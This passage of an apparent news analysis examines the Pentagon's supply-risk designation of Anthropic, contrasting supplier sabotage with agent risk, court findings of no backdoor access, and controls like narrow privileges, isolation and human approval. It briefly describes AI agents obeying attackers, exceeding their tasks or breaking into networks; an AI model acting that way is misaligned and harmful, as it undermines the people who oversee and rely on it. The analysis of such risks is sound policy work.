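|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong | The company sabotages, alters or withdraws its model | The model makes a mistake, obeys an attacker or exceeds its task |
| Which products it affects | Those of one company | Those of every company |
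| Useful evidence | The company's access, ownership and control of updates | Tests, incidents and records of the agent's actions |
| Possible response | Another supplier, or control over every update | Narrow privileges, isolation and human approval |

At a hearing in May, two appeals judges relied partly on the second concern. Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "unpredictable", and Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both descriptions apply equally to Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, which the Pentagon offers on GenAI.mil. Unpredictability is a good reason to restrict every agent, but it can't explain why the government excluded only one company.

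The government therefore needs a reason to distrust Anthropic in particular. It told the California court that the department couldn't trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models because the company's public criticism had become increasingly hostile. This reflects a reasonable concern, since buyers can't inspect a large model thoroughly and so depend on its maker more than they would with ordinary software. A hostile supplier could hide a weakness in a new version, and Hegseth's 30-day rule leaves little time to find it. Hegseth also told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "veto power" over the department. An armed force has good reason to avoid a supplier whose conditions might interfere with a lawful operation.

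The evidence of sabotage is much weaker. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor access to its models once they are running in a national security system. The company can't see how the military uses Claude or enforce its usage policy by technical means. It had also passed an 18-month vetting process for a top-secret clearance. Even after the designation, the department kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

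Anthropic's two restrictions were partly about how an agent behaves. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. His objection to mass surveillance also rested on the company's values and on gaps in existing law. The Pentagon could accept his technical warning and still insist that military commanders, not a supplier, should decide how to respond to it.

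Replacing Claude with another company's model might settle whether the military can trust its supplier, but the military would need the same limits on the new agent. Stanton told Harper that the defences against an AI system breaking into a network are the same whether or not anyone intended the attack.
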